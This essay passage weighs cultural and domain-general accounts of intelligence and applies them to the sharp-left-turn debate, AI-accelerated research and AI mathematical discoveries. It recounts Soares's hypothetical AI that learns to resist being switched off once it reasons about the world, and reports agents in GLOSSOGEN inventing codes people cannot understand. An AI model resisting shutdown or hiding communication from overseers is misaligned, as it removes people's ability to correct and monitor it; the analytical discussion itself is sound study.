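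Shtulman and Legare (2020), in *Competing Explanations of Competing Explanations*, tested whether word associations could explain the delays. They gave 134 students 400 statements each about life and matter, and counted how often the key words appeared together in a large collection of documents. The students also rated how well each thing fitted the intuitive theory, for instance whether it moves on its own, has goals and senses its surroundings. The ratings explained 35% of the variation in accuracy between statements and 26% of the variation in speed, while word associations explained only 10% and 5%.

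This is good evidence that the delays don't come only from which words people are used to hearing together. It doesn't rule out the olive explanation, because something that moves, has goals and senses its surroundings is also a typical living thing. Shtulman and Legare also reply to the objection about ambiguous words that scientists have the same delays, but scientists use everyday language too, so they face the same ambiguity.

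Better experiments could separate these explanations. Researchers could test for ordinary hesitation over unusual examples by checking whether people are slower to accept that coral is alive than to accept equally unusual members of categories that children don't misunderstand. If they aren't, the hesitation over coral can be explained without a surviving childhood theory. Replacing words like "weight" with words that have no everyday meaning would show how much of the delay comes from ambiguity.

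To test diSessa's view, researchers could give each person many problems that look different but depend on the same principle. Someone with an impetus theory should make the same mistake throughout, while someone whose intuitions are separate fragments should make it only in some settings. If people answer a question by suppressing the idea that only moving things are alive, they should be briefly slower on a following question for which that idea gives the right answer. The most direct test of whether intuitive theories survive would be to follow the same children into adulthood and see whether those who held the theory longest have the longest delays.

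### What persistence implies about general intellect

Trained scientists seem to keep some traces of their earlier ways of thinking. This fits the idea that science is an added skill, tied to the subjects in which people learn and practise it. It could also help explain why the Lille students misjudged the weighted wheel despite their background in physics. The lesson on life made people better at questions about life but not about matter. This is weaker evidence that the skill is tied to particular subjects than it seems, because people would learn little about gases from a few minutes on algae, however general their intellect.

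Shtulman and Harrington suggest that a scientist's surroundings help keep intuitive and scientific thinking apart. Running experiments, analysing data and talking with colleagues prompt the scientist to use the scientific theory. If so, culture supplies both the theory and many of the reminders to apply it.

However, a general intellect that revises its beliefs wherever they are wrong might still have good reason to keep an old one, so the premise may not count against such an intellect. A box pushed across a carpet soon stops, just as the impetus theory predicts. Hubbard (2022) notes that some researchers regard impetus as a rule of thumb for quick judgements rather than a theory. Although relativity is more accurate, physicists still use Newton's mechanics for most purposes because it is simpler and nearly always close enough. Keeping two theories and choosing between them can be a sign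 of intelligence.

To choose well, a person also has to notice that the quick answer may be wrong, hold it back and switch to another way of thinking. These are executive functions, which work on many kinds of problem and which Heyes includes in the genetic starter kit. Tardiff (2020) describes progress in linking executive function to building new concepts. If the link is causal, people depend on a general ability both to learn science that conflicts with intuition and to use it afterwards. A defender of the domain-general account can therefore accept the fourth premise. The Alzheimer's patients are a reason for caution, however, because their trouble with biology didn't extend to similar tasks about objects.

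The delays are also small. Averaged over the ten fields, they were under a second in each group of older adults, and they were about two seconds on fractions, where they were longest. Outside the laboratory, a physicist can spend an afternoon on a problem, write out the steps and ask a colleague to check them.

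## What human evolution does and does not predict about AI

People can do physics, even though being good at physics did not help their ancestors have more children. The case for expecting a sharp left turn, in which an AI's abilities suddenly spread to many fields but its alignment does not, rests largely on this precedent. Nate Soares set out the case in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Eliezer Yudkowsky, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had already defended much of the same argument in a debate with Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

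### Humans as a precedent

The argument has four premises.

1. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce.
2. A fairly small change to an ape's brain gave humans general intelligence.
3. Human abilities then spread to fields that selection had never favoured, such as rocketry.
4. Human goals did not stay tied to reproduction.

By analogy, developers might train an AI on a range of tasks until a small further change extends its abilities to physics, biotechnology and psychology. They might then find that the aims they had trained into it did not carry over to those fields.

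Yudkowsky argues that the change was small because selection works by adding genes, and it had time to add relatively few after the human and chimpanzee lines split. Humans gained many abilities in that time, so a small change to a brain design must be able to produce many abilities. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of what makes a human brain work, but far less than 10% of the human effect on the world.

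Soares explains why training might give an AI general skill without giving it the goals its developers wanted. Many different tasks reward the same habits, such as forming accurate beliefs and planning well, so training on enough of them tends to produce general skill. But a skilful planner can have almost any goal, and there is no equally strong pressure towards the goals its developers wanted. He imagines a company that has trained an AI to let certain characters in a game switch it off. Once the AI can reason well about the wider world, it works out that it will achieve more if it keeps running, and it stops behaving as it was trained to.

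### What the cultural account disputes

On the cultural account, the change in the brain led to the spread of abilities only indirectly, by letting people accumulate knowledge that then enabled them to work in new domains. People had brains of modern size long before they began farming, about 12,000 years ago. Whatever the change in the brain was, it did not quickly give people skills such as engineering.

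Stout and Hecht (2017) use the term "individual cognition" for the view that humans have more complex cultures mainly because individuals evolved greater intelligence. Yudkowsky's view is close to this, although he grants that nuclear engineering also took "some added cognitive tech that didn't require new brainware". Soares mentions the objection that culture gave humans their advantage, but he doesn't answer it.

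The cultural account still allows for a sudden jump. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an essay on Christiano's views, points out that a small improvement in copying can have a large effect. If each learner has a probability p of copying a skill correctly, the skill passes through an average of 1 ÷ (1 − p) people before someone gets it wrong. That is 10 people when p is 90%, 20 when it is 95% and 100 when it is 99%. A slightly better brain could therefore have led to far more culture. A commenter replied that some skills are easier to copy than others, so people would have become able to pass on fishing long before house-building, and the total number of skills might have grown gradually.

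### Christiano's reply

Christiano accepted that the human jump was abrupt. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, he argued that evolution had not been selecting for the abilities that produced the jump. A chimpanzee gains little by being better at technology or at passing on knowledge. Even among humans, passing on knowledge helps the group far more than it helps the person who does it, and selection acts mostly on individuals. Simple changes that would have made apes much better at accumulating culture could therefore go unused for millions of years.

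AI developers choose systems for their usefulness at every stage, so Christiano expects them to adopt any change that makes systems more useful as soon as it becomes available. Progress would then be smoother, though still very fast by ordinary standards. He predicted that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* compared evolution to a physics student who comes to need abstract algebra and learns it quickly. Tests of the student's algebra alone would have shown a sudden leap, even though the student had been making steady progress in physics.

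Yudkowsky replied that it doesn't matter here what evolution selected for. Evolution produced humans without being directed toward them, so designs exist in which a small change has an enormous effect, and AI developers could come across one too. He compared self-improving AI to a nuclear reactor, since two nearly identical reactors can behave very differently. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the last, almost none are left after 10,000 generations, but if the figure is 1.001, there are about 22,000 times as many as at the start.

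Developers can also miss simple improvements. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* cites the example of neural networks, which AI researchers dismissed for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book about them. The essay gives only a 30% probability to the claim that developers will continually pursue every simple, powerful change. If computers improve while developers neglect an idea, the idea may have a much larger effect when someone tries it. Christiano gives a good reason to expect smaller jumps than evolution produced, but his argument holds only to the extent that developers notice the improvements available to them.

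### Pope's arithmetic

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, went further than Christiano and tried to explain the whole human jump. Animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly everything they learn is lost when they die. Only their genes carry information forward, and natural selection changes those slightly each generation. Human culture saves part of what each generation learns.

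Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, estimated how much difference this makes. He assumed that a brain updates itself twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, or about 630 million seconds.

2 × 630 million ≈ 1.2 billion updates per generation

If culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of this learning, that leaves:

1.2 billion ÷ 10,000 ≈ 120,000 updates

Genes get one update in the same period. So if an update to a brain is worth as much as an update to the genes, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. Pope thinks the brain's updates are probably worth more. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, but the conclusion can hold even if the estimates are far off. If culture preserved only one part in 100 million, culture would still advance about 12 times faster.

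On this account, humans leapt ahead because evolution had been wasting almost everything brains learned. Pope argues that AI developers waste nothing comparable, because they put most of their computing power into one long training run and keep the result. They usually start each new model from scratch, but each run is much larger than the one before. If each used ten times as much computing power as the last, all the earlier runs together would equal only 11% of the newest. Reusing them perfectly would therefore bring a modest gain, far less than a factor of 100,000.

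Pope says developers would have to build one learning system inside another, give the inner one about a billion times more learning than the outer one, and let it run unsupervised to repeat evolution's leap. He compares this to a car company using landmines as hubcaps, and says other manufacturers would have nothing to learn if its cars exploded.

### Objections to Pope

Pope's argument starts from the claim that what an animal learns dies with it. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, objected that much of it survives. Young animals imitate their parents, and parents pass on chemical signals, useful microbes and altered surroundings, such as a beaver's dam. If evolution had so many ways to save learning, it is odd that such a large gain was still available when humans came along.

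Pope answered that these channels had reached their limit, so each generation of animals gets the same benefit from its parents as the one before. As a made-up example, suppose genes add one unit of useful information per generation.

| | After 10 generations | After 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Genes alone | 10 | 1,000 |
| Genes plus a channel that holds 50 units | 60 | 1,050 |
| Genes plus a channel to which each generation adds 50 units | 510 | 51,000 |

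This is the ratchet effect again, and it answers the arithmetical part of Kulveit's objection. But animals already saved some of their learning, so Pope now has to explain what removed the limit and so caused the human jump. His calculation doesn't identify what did.

Kulveit doubts that the cause was simply a greater capacity to pass on information. He suggests that culture was a new search process that ran across many brains at once, continued after they died, and found fire, symbolic communication and the division of labour. In his thought experiment, repeating one particular string of 128 bits gives people a magic power. People might be able to pass on 128 bits for ages before anyone found the right string, and then everything would change at once. If culture began like that, a similarly sudden change could happen in AI systems. Kulveit doesn't claim that culture did begin this way, only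 that nobody understands its origin well enough to say that its causes are absent from AI.

A commenter on Pope's essay noted that a second acceleration followed the invention of farming. People had been passing on knowledge for tens of thousands of years by then, so the start of that practice can't explain it. The commenter suspected that the explanation lies in human intelligence more generally. The cultural account offers a simpler explanation, which requires no change in individual minds. Farming supported far more people who could learn from one another, and writing later preserved what they knew. But this explanation also means that one population can go through more than one sharp acceleration, which is a reason for caution about AI.

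Pope's claim that AI training avoids the loss is also open to dispute. Kulveit noted that if someone explained a new idea to GPT-4 and then opened a new conversation, the idea would not carry over. This is somewhat like the loss of an animal's learning when it dies.

Newer models that write out long chains of reasoning have revived the comparison, because they may do a lot of work on one problem before training changes the model. Pope's defenders reply that developers can train on the reasoning itself, whereas evolution never had access to an animal's thoughts. They add that the model keeps its earlier training when it starts the next problem.

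Pope concludes that, because the mechanisms differ, evolution provides no evidence at all about AI. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz disputes this in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. He argues that if civilisation had taken millions of years of steady improvement and humans consciously tried to have as many descendants as possible, people would surely have found that reassuring about AI. The actual history, he reasons, should therefore worry them at least a little. Pope replied in a comment that such a world would contradict nearly everything he believes about how learning systems improve.

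Their disagreement is about how likely the peculiarities of evolution were to produce the human jump in intelligence on their own. Suppose someone starts with a 20% belief that intelligence tends to jump suddenly wherever it develops, and that such a tendency would certainly have produced the human jump. If the peculiarities of evolution would certainly have produced it too, as Pope thinks, the belief should stay at 20%. If they had only a 50% chance of producing it, the belief should rise to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or about 33%. Pope's certainty is hard to justify because, as Kulveit rightly says, the origin of culture is poorly understood. Human history is therefore weak evidence for a sharp left turn.

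### Slower or faster

The cultural account can suggest that AI progress will be slower, because an AI that matched one human brain would be only one more contributor to a collective brain of billions of people. Pope adds that humans became competent in more fields as science gave them more to learn from, so he sees no reason to expect an AI's abilities to broaden suddenly without broader training data.

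*Limits to Learning* makes a stronger version of this argument, that any mind needs data and has to get most of it by trial and error. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero took only days to surpass what humans had learned about the board game Go over centuries, but it could generate unlimited practice by playing against itself, and nobody can practise taking over the world that way. The essay goes too far in claiming that individual humans are hardly more intelligent than chimpanzees, since apes raised in human homes had access to much of the data that human children get and learned far less from it. The main argument is also much weaker in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming.

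The same account can also give a reason to expect faster progress. Every surgeon has to spend years acquiring the skill, but a developer can copy a trained model exactly in the time it takes to copy a file. For exact copies, the copying loss α in Henrich's equation is zero. A population of AI systems could therefore keep a skill that a human population of the same size would lose, and one system's discovery could reach all the others the same day.

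A million identical models might all get stuck on the same solution, as Derex and Boyd's fully connected groups did, unless developers make them try different approaches.

On the cultural account, forecasts should depend more on how many AI systems there are, how well they share what they learn, and how quickly they can test ideas than on when a single AI becomes as clever as a person.

### AI that does AI research

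Pope allowed that AI might improve very quickly, and he described two ways it could happen. AI systems could contribute to AI research, with progress accelerating sharply around the time they contribute more than humans do, or they could gather new training data for themselves. He expected either to be less abrupt than the human jump and easier to study in advance.

AI systems do a growing share of AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's engineers ship, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Anthropic says an AI able to develop its own successor without help does not exist yet and is not inevitable.

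In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own research was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

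Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) concludes that Anthropic has already reached what its safety policy calls dramatic acceleration, roughly a doubling of the pace that is plausibly due to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the investigation, adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Whether a gain in research speed compounds depends on how much research each further doubling takes. Suppose the first doubling of research speed takes a year. If every later doubling needs the same amount of research, the second takes six months, the third takes three months, and all of them fit within two years. If each doubling needs twice as much research as the last, each still takes a year.

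A doubling is far smaller than the factor of 100,000 in Pope's calculation, and it has come gradually, which fits what he and Christiano expected better than it fits a single leap. But Mowshowitz had already argued in his response to Pope that AI doing AI research closely resembles people working out how to teach one another, which is how Pope explains the human jump. He also pointed out that farming societies lasted for millennia and industrial ones for centuries, so a change that takes only a few years would still be abrupt. Measurements of AI research are now much better evidence about the speed of AI progress than human evolution is.

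### Whether human goals came loose

A sharp left turn requires both fast progress and a failure of alignment. As evidence that alignment would fail, Soares notes that people enjoy sex and good food, as their ancestors did, but use contraception and would refuse to give up tasty meals to have more descendants. Selection shaped people to leave descendants, but they pursued other goals once they could think for themselves.

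Some critics reply that humans have done extremely well by evolution's standard, since there are about 8 billion humans and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. Others answer that birth rates in many rich countries are too low to sustain their populations. Mowshowitz suggests that selection used to constrain culture because cultures changed slowly. For example, a religious order whose members had no children could never become a large share of the population. Now habits can spread much faster than selection can remove them.

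Pope objects that Soares compares the wrong things. Soares treats modern humans as a system that evolution trained in one environment and deployed in another, where it misbehaved. But nobody alive today was trained among ancient foragers, because each person starts with a largely untrained brain and learns from the world they grow up in. Modern and ancient humans are therefore separate training runs on different data, and it is unsurprising that they want different things. This difference gives little evidence about whether a single trained AI will change its goals when it meets a new situation.

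Pope seems to be right about most of what people value. A woman who wants to be a violinist, for example, learned to want that during her own lifetime. The comparison with AI works better for the parts of the brain that people inherit ready-made. The taste for sugar helped foragers find ripe fruit but now operates in a world of soft drinks, so it is much more like a system running outside the conditions that shaped it. A forager who moved to a city as an adult would be an even closer match to a deployed AI, because the forager's learned goals would also be operating in a new environment.

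Mowshowitz accepts for the sake of argument that each human is a fresh training run, but does not find this reassuring. Developers also keep training new models on new data with new methods. If the resulting goals depend on the details of each run, success with one model does not guarantee success with the next.

Pope answers that developers' methods have mostly carried over so far. For instance, he expected techniques for training models on human feedback to keep working, with some adjustment, when researchers changed a model's size or design. He suggested testing this by picking an alignment method and a capability improvement at random and checking whether the improvement makes the method less effective. Mowshowitz objects that such tests compare models of broadly similar ability, while Soares's prediction is about what happens when ability rises far beyond that level.

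Developers have an advantage over evolution because they can examine a model's behaviour during training and correct it, whereas evolution could not intervene when a child began to want the wrong things. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, traces part of the disagreement to how much of this supervision people expect. People who expect humans to check an AI's work throughout tend to be less worried than those who expect it to learn and act largely on its own.

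## AI trained on the human record

A language model begins by learning to predict text. Its developers show it part of a passage, compare its guess with the actual next word, and adjust the model to make that word more likely. They repeat this over a large part of what people have written. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Someone reading at a normal pace for eight hours a day would need roughly 250,000 years to read that much.

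Predicting text well takes more than vocabulary. The word after "the capital of Peru is" depends on a fact, and the next line of a worked calculus problem depends on the chain rule and Leibniz's notation for it. A proof that starts by assuming the opposite of its conclusion usually goes on to derive a contradiction, so a model that can predict such proofs has learned a way of arguing as well as some theorems. In Heyes's terms, human writing contains both grist and many examples of what the mills do.

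Children learn these skills from people who demonstrate, correct and encourage, but a model learns a surprising number of them from writing alone. It can then use writing much as people do. For example, if it writes out a long multiplication step by step, it can read the carried digits back from its own text.

### Practice that isn't in the text

Mathematicians publish finished proofs and throw away most of their failed attempts, so the written record is a better guide to results than to how people search for them. Developers make up for this with reinforcement learning. They give a model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests, and let it attempt each one many times, then adjust the model to make the steps in its successful attempts more likely.

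Suppose a model solves a kind of problem 5% of the time. In 64 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%, so training will nearly always have a success to reinforce. As the success rate rises, developers can move on to harder problems. But a model that never succeeds learns nothing from this practice, so it helps to start with the methods in human text.

The students in Lille improved their wheel in a similar way, by keeping whatever arrangements happened to work. A model can do this over millions of attempts that no human wrote.

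### Models as a cultural technology

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) class large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, as technologies that let people use what other people know. They argue that it is a mistake to think of the models as intelligent agents. A market price condenses the knowledge of many buyers and sellers into one number, which people can use without understanding the whole economy. Likewise, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants, and on the workers who rated the model's answers during training.

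Such technologies pass on discoveries that somebody else has to make. Farrell and colleagues think large models lack some abilities that humans and other animals have, including testing beliefs against a changing world and setting new goals. They expect a model to be most accurate in situations that are common in its training data and least accurate in rare or entirely new ones, and they don't think making current designs bigger will change this. They allow that other kinds of AI might one day innovate, and that large models might help people find unexpected connections between fields.

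The prediction that models transmit more than they innovate drew on earlier experiments by Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik, published in 2024. In one, people and models had to choose an object for drawing a circle without a compass. A ruler goes with a compass but doesn't help draw a circle, while a round-bottomed teapot works if you trace around it. The models, which are now several generations old, were fairly good at saying which objects go together but less reliable than children and adults at picking the teapot.

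Cosma Shalizi, one of Gopnik's co-authors on the 2025 article, developed the idea in a March 2026 talk, *Aware of All Internet Traditions* (Shalizi, 2026). He argues that generative AI retrieves and combines information according to formulas, that much of human culture is formulaic too, and that formulas are traditions. He concludes that generative AI is "mechanized/prosthetic tradition". He also quotes the historian Jacques Barzun, who distinguished intelligence, which dies with its owner, from intellect, the shared stock of signs, habits and chains of reasoning that intelligent people leave behind. Creating the alphabet took many acts of intelligence, but anyone can now learn it. By Barzun's definition, a language model plainly has access to intellect, and the dispute is about whether it also has intelligence.

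Evans, another co-author of the 2025 paper, has since given the models a more active role. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) still calls AI a cultural and social technology but describes it as a mirror and an engine of culture. Researchers use models to measure what people think, while the same models write more and more of what people read.

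### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid can produce many such pairs. Each point in the middle of a large grid has only four neighbours at distance 1, but it has 12 at distance 5, because 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². It has 24 at a distance of about 18, because 325 is the sum of two squares in three ways. Shrinking the grid until the chosen distance equals one unit makes all these pairs one unit apart.

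The number of such neighbours grows with the size of the grid, but more slowly than any fixed power of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) pairs, where ε is a fixed positive number. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) give a shorter version of the proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* and trace most of its parts to earlier work.

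| Ingredient | Origin | What it does in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points treated as numbers | Erdős's grid | Gives a pattern to generalise |
| An endless supply of larger number systems | Golod and Shafarevich | Keeps the points from spreading out too much |
| Primes that break into many factors | Several, including Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna | Supplies a huge number of combinations |
| A counting argument about those factors | Ellenberg and Venkatesh | Turns combinations into steps of length one |
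| Ever larger systems with the primes held fixed | New to this problem | Beats the grid |

The argument starts by treating the grid point (a, b) as the complex number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. In this number system, 5 is not prime, because it equals (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which lies one unit from zero. Adding a number of this kind to any point gives another point one unit away, so the aim is to find as many such numbers as possible.

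Two whole numbers, a and b, specify a point on the grid. The model used number systems that need 2f whole numbers, and let f grow without limit. In a suitable system, an ordinary prime breaks into f pairs of factors. If each pair offers ten choices, there are 10^f combinations. Some combinations don't correspond to a number in the system. But the combinations fall into a limited number of classes, and comparing two in the same class gives a number of length one. If there are 2^f classes, one of them must contain at least 5^f combinations.

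The number of points, n, also grows with f. If n is 1,024^f and each point has 2^f neighbours at unit distance, then each point has n^0.1 neighbours, because 2 is 1,024^0.1, and there are about n^1.1 pairs. The actual gain in the exponent, ε, is far smaller, about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ in the example that Alon and colleagues work out, but any fixed gain refutes the conjecture.

Mathematicians had used infinite sequences of number systems before, mostly for problems in many dimensions, such as designing codes. Using them for points on a flat surface was much less natural. Will Sawin, one of the contributors, explains that if you keep one system and let the grid grow, every system gives the same result as Erdős's grid, so there is no sign that the choice of system matters. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample and thought of using larger and larger systems, but found the idea too hard to think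 through.

Thomas Bloom lists what a human would have needed to find the proof: time for the problem, willingness to spend it on the chance that Erdős was wrong, belief that other number systems were worth trying, and good knowledge of the relevant number theory. If one mathematician in ten met each condition, and the conditions were unrelated, only one in 10,000 would meet all four. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks a team with the right expertise would have found a counterexample if it had tried, but nobody had a reason to assemble such a team.

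### The matrix multiplication exponent

A matrix is a table of numbers, and the usual way to multiply two n-by-n matrices takes n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. You can divide a large matrix into four blocks, divide those again, and use his method at each step, so the number of operations grows roughly as n^2.81. Maier (2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371 by 2024, and that many expected the true value to be 2. In autumn 2026 OpenAI released AI-generated proofs that the exponent is exactly 9/4, or 2.25.

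| Exponent | Steps when n is 1,000, ignoring constant factors |
|---|---|
| 3 (usual method) | 1 billion |
| 2.81 (Strassen) | 270 million |
| 2.371 (2024) | 13 million |
| 2.25 (2026) | 5.6 million |

The October proof, which showed that 9/4 is achievable, combined two familiar subjects: polynomial multiplication and the asymptotic spectrum, a theory Strassen developed in the 1980s. Multiplying two polynomials with ten coefficients each takes 100 multiplications by the school method, but 19 are enough. The asymptotic spectrum gives calculations numerical scores that limit how efficiently one can be converted into another.

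The proof also needed new parts, including ways to convert one polynomial multiplication into several other calculations. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) singles out a rule for separating parts of a calculation that share an input or output.

The proof showed that faster methods exist but didn't provide one. Pass (2026) then built them explicitly in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, using an extended version of one of the AI's conversions. His methods work like Strassen's but with bigger blocks. For example, multiplying 16-by-16 matrices with 512 multiplications instead of 4,096 would give an exponent of 9/4, because 16 to the power 9/4 is 512. Pass's methods get arbitrarily close to 9/4. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) showed in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* that the ingredients of the October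 proof can't lower the exponent any further.

That left open whether some entirely different method could. In November OpenAI released a 111-page AI-generated proof that none can, and OpenAI says it has also formalised the exponent's value so that a computer can check it. According to the proof, anyone with a faster method could use it repeatedly to shrink certain networks that check whether all the words in a list are different, until the networks were smaller than a separately proved minimum, which is impossible. The proof assigns each calculation a number that behaves like a distance, which turns a question about arithmetic into one about geometry. Maier describes the argument as long, new and dependent on other new manuscripts. It has much less in common with the existing literature than the unit distance proof does.

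### Recombination or new concepts

If models only pass on and recombine what people have written, they should solve problems by combining known tools and rarely introduce new concepts. Mathematicians' assessments of whether models fit this pattern changed over the year.

In May, W. T. Gowers wrote that he was relieved to learn the AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture instead of proving it, because a proof would probably have needed a major new idea. He suggested measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. A series of ten yes-or-no hints has 1,024 possible versions, so a tireless searcher can try them all without being given the hints. A series of 40 has about a trillion. Gowers guessed that the disproof needed only a short series, beginning with "look for a counterexample". Arul Shankar, writing in the same collection, was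 more impressed and thought the model had shown it could have "original ingenious ideas".

The August 2026 essay *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* divides AI's mathematical results into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques. It reports no example so far of an AI developing "a substantial new conceptual framework", but predicts one sooner rather than later.

Another result from August shows that a model can overcome errors in the record. A researcher using Claude, Anthropic's model, found what mathematicians call a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere, which people had been looking for since 1947. Kakaes explains in *Transformation* that an influential 1996 paper had asserted that no such structure exists. A system that only passed on what it had read would presumably have repeated the mistake.

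In October OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 sets of problems. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) examined 38 of these sets, using AI to read the proofs and search for earlier versions of their main techniques. Many of the proofs applied established methods in new settings. One used a 1983 theorem about maps to settle a question about an infinite group. But Xie classed several techniques as new, including those used in proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions, and of the undecidability of Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions. He found no new theory on the scale of the most important ones of recent decades. His judgements are provisional, and he chose famous problems.

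On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that prime numbers never stray far from their expected distribution. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that computers can check. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), that is probably more Lean than people have ever written. Several independent checking programs accepted the proof within a day.

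Nobody can yet tell how much of the proof is new. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages. Alpöge himself called it unreadable. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians to need years to extract the ideas. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) suggested, a week after the announcement, that people would remember it as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in mathematics.

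The strict version of the cultural-technology prediction has failed, because models solved these problems even though no text contained the answers. A weaker version, that models work mainly by recombining what people already know, fits most of the results up to the summer. It fits November's matrix proof less well, and the Riemann proof isn't evidence for or against it until someone understands the proof.

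### Learning without the human record

DeepMind's program AlphaZero shows that a system can reach superhuman skill with no human examples. In 2017 it learned Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, from the rules alone. It used a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who was winning, and it used a search to look ahead from each position. The search usually found better moves than the network had suggested, so the program trained the network to imitate the search, then searched again with the improved network.

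AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself without studying human games, rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that players had worked out over centuries, and later played others more often. So exceptional skill at Go doesn't require inherited knowledge of how to play well. Competence can come from massive practice with perfect feedback as well as from culture.

Still, people invented Go, its rules and the learning method. Go also has a clear winner and a computer can play it millions of times, which isn't true of medicine or law. Mathematics lies in between, because a proof checker can determine whether a proof is valid, much as the rules of Go determine who has won, but not whether a theorem is worth proving. A system that started from axioms alone could produce a vast number of correct theorems that no mathematician would want to read. The most celebrated mathematical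 problems that AI has worked on came from the human record, along with the definitions needed to state them.

### Inherited knowledge and the ability to use it

Both sides of the dispute can cite the discoveries of 2026 as evidence. A defender of the cultural argument can point out that the unit distance proof relies on decades of number theory, and that the model was trained on more of it than any specialist in geometry has read. Daniel Litt, another contributor to Alon and colleagues' collection, suggests that mathematicians missed such solutions partly because they specialise so narrowly. On this view, the model connected fields within the collective brain whose specialists rarely talk to each other.

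A defender of the domain-general account can reply that storing the same number theory, as a library does, is not enough to produce a disproof. The model also had to choose an unpopular direction, try many ideas and recognise the good one. Shankar notes that it went through ideas quickly until it reached the crucial one and then worked methodically.

The answer depends on who is being compared, as it did with the physicist, the forager and the chimpanzee. Many able mathematicians had tried and failed to solve the unit distance problem. Most of them knew less number theory than the model that solved it, so inherited knowledge helps explain its success. But the models of 2023 had trained on most of the same literature and came nowhere near a solution. The main change between 2023 and 2026 was in the models' ability to use this knowledge, which improved with larger models, better training and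 far more practice on checkable problems.

That comparison is some evidence for the domain-general account, because it shows that the human record is not enough by itself. But the ability that improved may not be fully general, since developers trained it largely on mathematics and programming. Training equally capable models on human writing up to different dates would be more revealing. If a model trained only on writing up to 1950 could still find the unit distance construction, inherited number theory would matter less than it seems to.

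### Do AI agents build a culture of their own?

People are already building on AI's discoveries, as cumulative culture requires. Pass extended one of the AI's conversions, and Xie reports using a lemma from one of the October manuscripts to extend a result about simple circuits to more complicated ones. Several research groups have asked whether AI agents can build on one another's discoveries.

In *GLOSSOGEN*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) paired agents to treat an imaginary cube-shaped alien. One agent could see the symptoms and the other had the list of treatments, so they had to talk. The agents could send only 150 characters per round in some runs and 2,000 in others. In half the runs, they could also discuss their performance between rounds without a limit.

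When the limit was tight and the agents could hold these discussions, those running on the strongest models invented compact codes that people couldn't understand. The codes had a grammar of sorts, in that the agents could form and interpret messages that neither had used before. Agents running on weaker models failed to invent a code under the same conditions.

The researchers then replaced one agent with a newcomer that saw earlier messages and actions but not the discussions in which the agents had agreed on the code. Newcomers learned the code from seeing it used, sometimes asking what a term meant, and even models too weak to invent a code could learn one. Similarly, almost anyone can learn to use zero, but very few societies invented it. This pattern fits the mixed view, in which a population benefits from able inventors long after they are gone. The experiment shows invention and transmission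 more clearly than improvement over many generations, and Stengel-Eskin and colleagues claim only a potential for cumulative culture.

*TERRALINGUA* (2026) describes a simulated world in which agents need food, have limited lifespans and can leave behind written notes and rules. The underlying models don't change, so anything that accumulates must accumulate in these texts. Later agents built on what earlier ones had written, producing branching families of documents. Agents also divided up work and tried to set up governments. But they had learned about governments from human writing before the simulation began, so they may have been reproducing our culture instead of creating their own. An AI system also determined what counted as a social norm or an innovation.

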